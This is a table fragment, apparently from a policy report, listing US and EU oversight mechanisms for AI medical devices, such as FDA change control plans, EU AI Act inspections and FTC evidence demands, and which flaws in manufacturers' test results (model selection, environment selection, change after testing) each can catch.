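| FDA enforces an authorised change control plan | Binding on manufacturers that have one | Model selection and change after testing, for planned updates |
| FDA receives reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Binding | Change after testing, if it causes serious harm |
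| EU authorities inspect test logs and data | From August 2028 for medical devices | Model selection, and environment selection among the hospitals in the logs |
| An EU notified body runs its own tests | From August 2028 for medical devices | Environment selection and model selection, if it uses new hospitals |
| EU law requires monitoring after sale | From August 2028 for medical devices under the AI Act | Change after testing, and environment selection if all types of customer supply confirmed diagnoses |
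| FTC demands the evidence behind an advertisement | Binding | Environment selection, if the claim covers more settings than the tests did |
| US health-IT rule requires disclosure of external validation to hospitals | In effect from January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 | Environment selection, if a hospital can compare itself with the test sites |
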